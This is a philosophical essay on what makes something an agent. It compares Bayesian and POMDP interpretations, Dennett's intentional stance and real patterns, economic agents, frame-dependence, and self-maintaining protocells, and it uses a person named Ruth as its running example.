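The treatment of beliefs comes from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They describe a machine by its internal states, its inputs and the probability of moving from one state to another after each input. An interpretation map, ψ (psi), assigns to each internal state m a belief ψ(m), which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states of an imagined world. The interpretation also includes a model of how that world changes and produces inputs. It is consistent if, whenever input i can take the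 machine from m to m′,

ψ(m′) = ψ(m) updated by Bayes' rule on input i

The condition does not apply to inputs that the machine, on this interpretation, considers impossible.

Biehl and Virgo add actions and a goal. Their machine has an output ω(m) that depends only on its internal state. They interpret the machine using a POMDP, whose observations are the machine's inputs and whose actions are its outputs. If π* is the optimal policy for that POMDP, the outputs must satisfy

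ω(m) = π*(ψ(m))

An agent, on this definition, is a machine together with a POMDP and an interpretation map that meet both conditions.

Suppose the part of Ruth that deals with umbrellas has two internal states. A forecast of rain puts it in state 1 and a forecast of dry weather puts it in state 2, whatever state it was in before. She takes her umbrella in state 1 and leaves it at home in state 2. We can interpret her as believing that half of all days are wet, that one day's weather doesn't affect the next, and that forecasts are right four times in five. We can also suppose that carrying an umbrella costs her 1 and getting caught in the rain without one costs her 4:

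| Internal state | Belief that it will rain | Expected cost with umbrella | Expected cost without | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 3.2 | takes it |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | leaves it |

After a forecast of rain, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, the belief we assigned to state 1. The calculation for state 2 works the same way. Ruth's umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so choosing the option with the smaller loss each day is also the best long-term policy. She therefore meets both conditions.

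Her beliefs need not be true. If the forecasts were worthless, she would still meet the conditions, because the conditions concern only how her beliefs and actions fit together. Nothing in her brain has to register the costs either, since the machine never observes its reward.

This allows very different interpretations. We could say that Ruth thinks forecasts are usually wrong, burns easily and carries the umbrella for shade. State 1 would then represent a belief of 0.8 that the day will be sunny, and getting caught in the sun without an umbrella would cost her 4. The internal states and outputs are the same as before. To choose between the two interpretations, we would have to observe more about Ruth, such as whether she opens the umbrella when it starts to rain.

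### Noise, errors and machines that pass too easily

Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to change exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, which people are unlikely to manage. Suppose Ruth thinks she would overlook keys in her coat one time in five. When she searched the coat and found nothing, her probability that the keys were there should have fallen from 0.5 to 0.17. If her brain ended up in a state that represented 0.2 instead, we could still interpret the change as correct by assuming she thinks she would overlook them one time in four. We can often explain away a single error like this by changing the model of the world we attribute to her, but many unrelated errors might leave no consistent interpretation. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision, not because living things satisfy them.

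Virgo and colleagues prove that if random variation lets a machine with finitely many states move from any state to any other after any input, every consistent interpretation assigns the same belief to all its states. Suppose Ruth mishears one forecast in a million. A forecast of rain can now lead to either of her two states. But Bayes' rule allows only one updated belief for a given prior belief and forecast, so both states have to represent that belief. The rarity of her mistakes doesn't matter, because the proof depends only on which changes are possible. π* then assigns both states the same action, but Ruth takes her umbrella in one and leaves it in the other, so she no longer solves any POMDP.

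She passes again if we move the boundary so that her input is the forecast she hears, not the one on the radio, because the mishearing then happens outside the machine. Biehl and Virgo, like Orseau and colleagues, assume that someone has already separated the machine from its surroundings, but in this case the result depends on where that boundary is drawn. Random activity inside nerve cells is harder to deal with, because treating it as an input too would mean drawing the boundary through individual neurons.

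Deterministic machines raise the opposite problem, because they all pass. To interpret such a machine as an agent, we imagine a world with one hidden state for each of the machine's internal states. We suppose that every input changes the world in the same way as it changes the machine, and that the machine is always certain which hidden state the world is in. We then assign a reward of 1 to whatever output the machine produces in each state. Under this interpretation, its beliefs are always up to date and its outputs are always optimal. A simple thermostat passes in this way. So does a rock, if we describe it as a machine with one state and one output, because we can interpret it as wanting to lie still.

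The definition therefore counts a rock as an agent and may exclude a slightly forgetful person. Biehl and Virgo present it as an example of what a formal definition of an agent could look like, and expect other assumptions to lead to other definitions. It may help us understand people mainly by making a claim about a particular set of beliefs precise enough to check against what happens in the brain.

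### Goals that fit any fixed behaviour

A similar problem arises if we look only at behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, suppose that an observer knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer then imagines an environment in which a success may occur at each step. If no other policy would be more likely to succeed there at least once, the observer can consistently say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants to succeed. Every system can be interpreted this way, because the observer can always imagine an environment in which success is equally likely whatever the system does.

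A stricter test could require the system's policy to be the only one with the best chance of success. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the mathematical companion paper, proves that a system can be interpreted this way if and only if its behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same action.

Any fixed rule, however odd, is the only best policy in some world. Suppose Ruth follows such a rule in a world where she has a three-in-four chance of success at every step as long as she has kept to it, and no chance once she has broken it. If she keeps to the rule, the probability that she has still not succeeded after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so she is certain to succeed eventually. Any other policy might break the rule before its first success, so its chance of success is less than 1. A partly random policy, however, is never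 the only best one in any world. It is equivalent to picking a fixed rule at random, so its chance of success is an average over those rules, and at least one of them must do at least as well.

We cannot tell from a system's behaviour alone what it believes or how its beliefs change, because both depend on how we interpret the system. Suppose Ruth wants at least one of two messages to reach a friend, and she can't see whether the first one arrived. Her choice of how to send the second matters only if the first failed, so she should act as if it did, even if it probably got through. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always interpret an optimal system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule with the extra assumption that it has not yet succeeded. They also show how to construct another environment, in which success can occur only once, where we can interpret the same system as updating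 its beliefs by Bayes' rule alone.

McGregor and colleagues describe their result about deterministic behaviour as a kind of "no-go theorem". If agents are systems that behave optimally for some goal, their behaviour does not distinguish them from other systems. They therefore doubt that the method Orseau and colleagues propose for separating agents from non-agents can work, even in principle.

Orseau and colleagues have a partial reply, because they compare how well different descriptions predict, not just whether a goal exists. Saying that Ruth believes she must follow her rule or fail for ever requires stating the whole rule, so this description is no simpler than describing her as a device. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't yet identify the better interpretations, and they suspect that such a belief would rarely, if ever, be a fruitful explanation of a real agent.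 But Orseau and colleagues' reply needs a reasonable measure of simplicity, and with a rich enough list of programs, the difference between a goal and a device depends heavily on the measure we choose.

McGregor and colleagues think the answer may lie in the limits on what a system can do. Their companion paper adapts a problem about an absent-minded driver who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit. All the exits look the same, and she can't remember whether she has passed one. If she always turns off, she leaves at the first exit, and if she never does, she stays on the motorway. If she turns off with probability p each time, she leaves at the second exit with probability (1 − p)p, which is highest at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal policy that needs no memory, although a driver with a memory could succeed every time. Someone who acts randomly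 may thus be doing the best her memory allows to reach a goal. To apply this to Ruth, we would first need to know which policies she can follow.

The theorem is a weaker objection to the proposal that agents adapt when the effects of their actions change. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave out a system's actual environment, whereas Kenton and colleagues change it. We can consistently say that the rock in the pipe believes it must lie still, but it will go on lying there when someone fits a wider pipe, whereas Ruth will stop carrying her umbrella once she finds out that it leaks.

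## Is agency a real property or a useful description?

Each test of agency required the person applying it to make a choice, such as which rival devices to consider or which variables to measure. Perhaps nobody has found the right test yet, or perhaps calling something an agent is only a convenient way of talking about it, and there is nothing for a test to find. Most people would accept the second possibility for a thermostat, but it is harder to accept for Ruth, who seems to want coffee regardless of how anyone describes her.

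### Patterns that anyone could find

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we can predict what something will do by taking one of three stances towards it. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. To take the intentional stance towards a human body, according to the course notes *Some Thoughts on Dennett*, we first credit it with the beliefs and desires it ought to have, then expect it to act rationally on them.

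If someone throws a brick at Ruth, we can take the intentional stance, attributing beliefs and desires to her, and predict that she will duck. In practice, we could never predict this by tracing the light from the brick to her eyes and the signals from her eyes to her muscles. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he argued that they would still be missing "something perfectly objective", the patterns that we can describe only from the intentional stance. On this view, Ruth would have beliefs and desires even if we could predict her behaviour from physics.

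Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explained what makes a pattern real. His example is a picture made up of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, but random errors have changed the colour of some dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the black and white bars in a few words, then correct the dots that don't fit. With an ideal code, the corrections would have these average lengths:

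| Share of dots with the wrong colour | Bits needed for corrections |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

When half the dots are wrong, mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description, because only noise is left. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it", so the bars were in the picture before anyone noticed them.

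We can't save space by calling the picture "F" and sending only that letter, because the receiver would need a list of names for every possible picture of 900 dots, and those names would take up to 900 bits each. The reward function that gives Ruth 1 for whatever she does has the same problem, because to use it we would need a complete list of what she does. "Ruth wants good coffee" does shorten the description of her behaviour, because it helps to predict what she does on thousands of mornings.

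Dennett also used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule, as an example. In principle, someone could arrange about ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. We could predict every cell perfectly by applying the rule. But anyone who recognised the chess program could predict much of what would happen by working out a good move for White. Making the same predictions cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The chess player is a real pattern in the grid, even though nothing about the grid is unknown.

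Several patterns can be real at once. Suppose two friends bet on which café Ruth will visit. One assumes she wants good coffee and wins eight bets in ten. The other also studies her habits and wins nine in ten, but takes an hour to prepare each bet. Both do better than chance, so Dennett would say that both have found real patterns, and that there may be no grounds for calling one right and the other wrong.

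The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires are real only if the same pattern also exists as structures in the brain. Dennett replied that a bird's wing obeys the principles of aerodynamics although those principles are not written anywhere in the bird. Collins's simulations suggest how people's choices could similarly fit a pattern that isn't stored in their brains, since memory and habit together produced choices that resembled a policy learned from reward. On Dennett's view, Ruth's preference for the better café would be a real pattern even if her brain stored no expected rewards. His argument therefore supports the as-if reading but not the mechanism reading.

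We can also find patterns in the behaviour of a thermostat. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts that we could say a thermostat closed its switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees. But one simple mechanism explains everything it does. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells. These activities are all ways of getting food, but a description of the animal's physiology probably wouldn't reveal anything that they share and its other activities lack. Ruth can similarly get coffee by walking to a café, mending her machine or ringing her brother. This is a real difference between her and the thermostat, and it explains why we gain so much more by crediting her with desires.

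However, we can't always infer a person's desires from a real pattern in their behaviour. Ruth's eating cake every night is equally consistent with her loving cake and maximising reward, or hating cake and minimising reward. When we take the intentional stance, we rule out the second possibility by assuming that she is roughly rational. This assumption is sensible, but we don't derive it from her behaviour.

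### Useful agents that are not people

Economists have relied on agents for well over a century, and Ross argues in *The Economic Agent* (2012) that these agents need not be people. In the 1870s, the economist William Stanley Jevons had people in mind, but only the part of them concerned with "lower", mostly material, wants. The modern economic agent is just a reference point for a utility function, which assigns numbers to options so that better ones score higher. One requirement is that the agent's choices are consistent, so if it gives up tea to get coffee, it must never give up coffee to get tea. Economists apply the idea to firms, households, countries and groups of neurons.

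Ross compares the agent to other concepts that economists have constructed, such as income. Economists define a person's income as the most they could spend in a year without ending it poorer, which is different from the salary shown on their payslip. We wouldn't tell economists to stop using income because it differs from salary, and Ross thinks we shouldn't tell them to replace agents with people either.

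On this view, a change of utility function means a change of agent, so evidence that people choose inconsistently doesn't refute the theory. The Ruth who leaves cake off her shopping list on Sunday and the Ruth who buys a slice on Friday could be two economic agents. This keeps each agent consistent, but it makes the theory much less informative about Ruth, because no change of mind can count against the theory if we can introduce a new agent whenever she has one. We still have to explain why Sunday's agent should care what Friday's agent eats. Ross can accept this, since he thinks economists' agents work best for things like markets, where individual people matter less. But then an agent model can be useful without the agent in it being a person.

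An agent model can also mislead someone who uses it to think about people, because it usually treats the agent's policy as fixed while the world changes. Suppose Ruth thinks of herself this way and puts off her tax return, expecting her policy to make her do it next week just as well as today. She may forget, and each delay makes delaying more of a habit. She may also treat her brother's unreliability as fixed and stop speaking to him, when he would have changed if she had asked.

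A policy that depends on a person's whole history can cover new habits and responses to criticism, so these mistakes don't show that people aren't agents. The mistakes come from using a simpler policy that leaves those things out. That policy may be good enough for predicting whether someone will have coffee tomorrow, but not for planning the next ten years.

### Four choices behind every verdict

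In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that something is an agent only relative to a reference frame. They define an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Using a thermostat as their main example, they claim that each of these four parts requires a prior choice, and these choices make up the reference frame.

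We first have to choose the agent's boundary. We could draw the thermostat's boundary around its sensor and switch, or include the boiler as well. We could draw Ruth's at her skin, or around her brain or a single circuit. Jiang showed that moving the boundary can change which policy is best.

To decide whether something is the source of its own actions, we have to choose which causes to consider. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its flapping. The thermostat is harder to classify. If we consider only the thermostat and the boiler, the thermostat starts the heating. If we add Ruth, who set the dial, we may say that she started it. We could in turn trace her decision to a cold night or a remark by her brother. To support this point, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues' finding that which things count as agents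 in a causal model depends on the model's variables.

The third choice is a standard for what counts as a goal. Behaviour doesn't determine a reward, so without a standard we could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C has the goal of setting the temperature to 20°C, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. The standard also affects which goals we attribute to people. When Ruth drums her fingers on a table, a loose standard would let us say her goal is to make a noise, while under a standard that requires better predictions she might have no goal at all.

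Finally, we have to decide what counts as adapting. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools, so its output adapts to the temperature, but it follows the same rule all year. If Ruth always returns to a café after a good cup and switches after a bad one, we can likewise say that she adapts, because her choices change with the coffee, or that she doesn't, because her rule stays the same.

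If all four parts of the definition depend on a frame, then so does agency. Abel and colleagues argue this philosophically, without a formal proof or a mathematical definition of a frame, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

### Does that make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. If Ruth is sitting on a train travelling at 100 km/h, her velocity is 100 km/h relative to the station and zero relative to her seat. Both figures are correct, and physicists can convert one into the other. Some facts, such as whether she bumps into the ticket inspector, are the same in every frame.

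Nobody has a general rule for converting judgements about agency from one frame to another. But some facts stay the same, at least when we move the agent's boundary. For instance, Sam's average result on the narrow road doesn't depend on whether we count his tremor as part of the agent.

Agency also looks less arbitrary than velocity. The station and the train are equally good frames for physics, but some frames for agency seem much better than others. Suppose we draw a boundary around the left half of Ruth and the lamp-post next to her. As soon as she walks away, we have to describe the two parts separately, and we can't explain how her left leg moves without mentioning the right one. A boundary around the whole of Ruth gives shorter descriptions and better predictions, so by Dennett's standard it captures a pattern that the other boundary misses. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that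 we might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power. If so, we would often have good reasons for our choice, although two frames might sometimes do equally well or predict different things well.

"Arbitrary" can mean that the definition of agency leaves a choice open, or that we have no good reason to choose one way rather than another. The argument about frames supports only the first, weaker claim.

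It also doesn't quite establish that every verdict depends on the frame. The claim about the source of action is only that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give opposite answers. The claims about boundaries and goals cover "nearly all" cases, and the one about adaptation covers many. Even where we have a choice of frame, all the reasonable choices may give the same verdict. Whether someone is tall depends on whom we compare them with, but a person of 2.2 metres is tall by any standard people actually use. Similarly, Ruth may be an agent in every frame we have reason to use for predicting what a person will do, while a rock is an agent only in very permissive frames. If so, this difference between Ruth and the rock doesn't come from our choice of frame.

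### A cell that makes its own boundary

Abel and colleagues took their definition largely from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, who draw the opposite conclusion from it in *Defining Agency* (2009). They accept that an observer can draw a line around anything, such as the desk, pen and lamp of a "workplace", but argue that a genuine agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings. If an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would also be an agent and need another observer, and so on forever.

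This is a good objection to the view that things become agents when somebody describes them as agents. It is less effective against Dennett, because his patterns exist even if nobody describes them.

It may still seem mysterious how anything could draw its own boundary. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, explains this with a protocell, a very simple model of an early living cell. It runs on three chemical reactions:

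A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste and M is a molecule that can form part of a membrane. The first reaction turns one A into B and some waste. B then becomes C and releases a membrane molecule. C combines with food to produce two As, so the cycle can start again with more material. The membrane molecules join around the reactions, keep the ingredients together and control how quickly food enters and waste leaves.

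A cell's membrane holds together the ingredients its reactions need, and those reactions replace the membrane's molecules as they decay. Biologists and philosophers call this mutual dependence organisational closure. Food and energy still pass through the cell, but the parts that control what happens to them depend on one another to keep existing.

Barandiaran and colleagues use this dependence to find the boundary. A process belongs to the system if it depends on at least one other process in the network, supports at least one other, and would run down if we isolated it. We can apply the same idea to the contents of the protocell's world:

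| | Does the network need it? | Does the network produce it? | Part of the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | yes | yes | yes |
| Food | yes | no | no |
| Waste | no | yes | no |

The answers don't depend on anyone's interests. In principle, we could check them by removing one thing at a time and seeing what stops.

Barandiaran and colleagues think norms arise the same way. If the membrane lets in too little food, the reactions run down, and if it lets in too much, the cell bursts. The membrane can therefore work well or badly, whereas a planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran contrasts the protocell with a tornado, which also keeps itself going for a while but can do nothing to survive when the weather changes.

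To be an agent, a system must also act, by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings in a way that helps to maintain it. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, who developed a similar theory, suggested that a cell does this when it pumps ions through its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues explain the requirement with cases in which something is missing:

| Case | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Gas in a container | The gas doesn't maintain a boundary of its own. |
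| Water seeping into a cell | The cell doesn't regulate the flow. |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | The mother does the regulating. |
| A tremor in Parkinson's disease | The movement serves no norm of the person's. |

A bacterium that swims towards food meets the requirements for being an agent. Sam's tremor would belong to his body without being one of his actions. Whether something counts as an action doesn't depend on where the energy comes from. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips fall in almost the same way, but the diver's own movements caused the change from standing to falling.

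### Does a person have only one such boundary?

Ruth's heart and lungs depend on each other, so both belong to the system. Her spectacles help her, but they would last for years in a drawer without her, so they probably don't belong to it. Her gut microbes live on what she eats and help her digest it, so they may count as part of the system, although each microbe also maintains itself.

Larger networks could also qualify as agents. Ruth buys bread from a baker, who uses the money to feed himself and keep the bakery running. If enough people depend on one another like this, a whole town might maintain itself. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, since they expect most natural agents to involve several overlapping kinds of self-maintenance, including metabolic, neural and social ones. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that systems with people among their parts can qualify as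 agents under criteria like theirs.

Self-maintenance therefore rules out many boundaries, including the one around half of Ruth and a lamp-post, but it leaves more than one. Abel and colleagues are right that we still have some choice, though the remaining options reflect facts about what depends on what.

The boundary also differs from the one that Barto drew around the component that learns from reward. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an agent acts as a whole, and they deny that a central controller can regulate it. A reward-learning circuit couldn't maintain itself without the rest of Ruth, so it isn't an agent in their sense, though it could still be a learner in Barto's. Finding out which part of Ruth learns from reward therefore wouldn't tell us which system keeps itself alive.

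### Following reward back to its source

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) ask where it comes from. If water rewards Ruth because it brings her body closer to the state it needs, what fixed that state? The usual answer is evolution, but Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution can't explain how self-maintaining things first arose, because it requires things that already survive and reproduce.

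Hamidi and Deacon think the explanation of agency must ultimately be physical. A candle flame is an orderly process, but it uses up the wax that sustains it. A living thing has to use energy in a way that preserves the conditions for its own survival. They suggest that this began with two processes working together, which they call autogenesis. In one, molecules speed up each other's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Alone, either process would soon stop. But if the reactions also produce the material for the container, the container keeps the reacting molecules together, and the reactions can rebuild it when it breaks.

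Hamidi and Deacon say that such a system produces its own norms because it can succeed or fail at persisting. A reinforcement learning agent whose designer chose its reward gets its norms only from that designer. The system preserves a relationship between the two processes. Different molecules could maintain that relationship, so the system could pass on its organisation before genes existed.

Hamidi and Deacon also question reinforcement learning's assumption that learning is a search for the best policy. They point out that evolution produces endless variety without aiming at anything, because organisms only have to be good enough to survive, and they suggest something similar may happen inside brains during a lifetime.

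The other is that every goal fits a single reward. They argue that evolution violates completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options, because nothing makes grass better or worse than grasshoppers. But completeness applies to the preferences of one agent, so Ruth may still be able to rank two cafés even if we can't rank two species. Their other example is closer to her life. Bodily needs often act as limits she must stay within, and goals with limits can violate independence, as her rule about cake did.

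The history of a reward also seems less important for Ruth than Hamidi and Deacon suggest. Suppose evolution gave her a taste for sugar because sugar helped her ancestors survive. That taste affects what she does, wherever it came from. If borrowed norms didn't count, we would have to decide whether she borrowed this one from evolution. Hamidi and Deacon regard their minimal kind of agency as necessary but not sufficient for a theory of human agency, and they haven't shown how a process like autogenesis would work in a brain.

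### Agency that looks ahead

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose a general theory that separates several things people call agency. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed if it tends to keep itself in conditions it can survive. It becomes an agent when it also anticipates what may happen and adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. Some systems can also change their own future needs and abilities.

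Ruth's body is goal-directed when it sweats in the heat, but she is an agent when she leaves the house early to avoid the midday sun. The distinction concerns processes over time, since a membrane or an enzyme has to function and be replaced before it decays. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that we can't understand this from a diagram of which parts produce which others unless it includes how long each process takes.

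On one view, Markov blankets are tools that modellers can derive once they understand how a system works. Candles, pendulums and power grids can all fit the kind of statistical description that supporters of the free energy principle use, but fitting it doesn't show which of them make their own boundaries. Ruth is similarly hard to locate by statistical independence alone. Her blanket might describe the separation between her and the street, but it would not explain what maintains that separation.

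López-Díaz and Gershenson also criticise other realists. They think that Moreno and Matteo Mossio risk treating agency as something that appears with life and needs no further explanation. They accuse Barandiaran and colleagues of being too permissive, since flames and thermostats can also return to a stable condition. The second criticism seems unfair, because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to produce its own norms and regulate its exchanges with its surroundings. A thermostat does not set its own target temperature, and a flame does very little to maintain its fuel supply.

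### Disagreements about words and about facts

Some of these disputes are about what to call an agent. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agents must acquire control over their behaviour by learning, and concludes that people are not agents at birth. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, even a bacterium swimming towards food is an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson require an agent to anticipate, while in reinforcement learning an agent only has to select actions. People using these definitions could all agree about what newborns, bacteria and thermostats can do. No experiment could show which definition is correct, although one may be more helpful than another for a given purpose.

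Whether self-maintenance favours one boundary is partly a factual question. We can find out which parts of Ruth would stop working without the others, and how quickly. If almost all the strong dependence were within her body, realists would have a good case for drawing the line there. If there were equally strong networks of dependence at many scales, there would be many agents according to their theory, and we would have to choose between them for other reasons.

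The deepest disagreement is over whether goals exist apart from an interpreter. Everyone can accept that a cell will die if its membrane lets in too little food. Realists conclude that the cell has a norm of its own, and that the membrane ought to let in more. A sceptic can object that a candle will go out if it runs short of wax, and we don't usually say it ought to have more. Realists can reply that the cell helps to bring about the conditions it needs, which the candle hardly does. This difference is real, but it remains unclear why a system that contributes to its own survival must have survival as its goal, when we could just say that such systems tend to last.

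Human goals make this harder, because people often want things that do nothing for their survival. Ruth might smoke, or risk her life to save a stranger. Barandiaran and colleagues can explain some of this, since they accept that habits and social roles can sustain themselves and have their own norms. A smoking habit leads Ruth to smoke, which strengthens the habit. But her body is also a self-maintaining system, and it would do better without cigarettes. If each system has its own norms, Ruth has norms for and against smoking, and we still have to say which of them are her goals.

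Using Dennett's approach, we can ask which goal best predicts what Ruth does across many situations. If she pays for a course to help her stop smoking, hides her lighter and asks her friends not to offer her cigarettes, then wanting to stop explains a great deal that the habit alone does not. That pattern would exist even if nobody noticed it. But we still assume that she is roughly rational when we call stopping her goal and the cigarettes her lapses.
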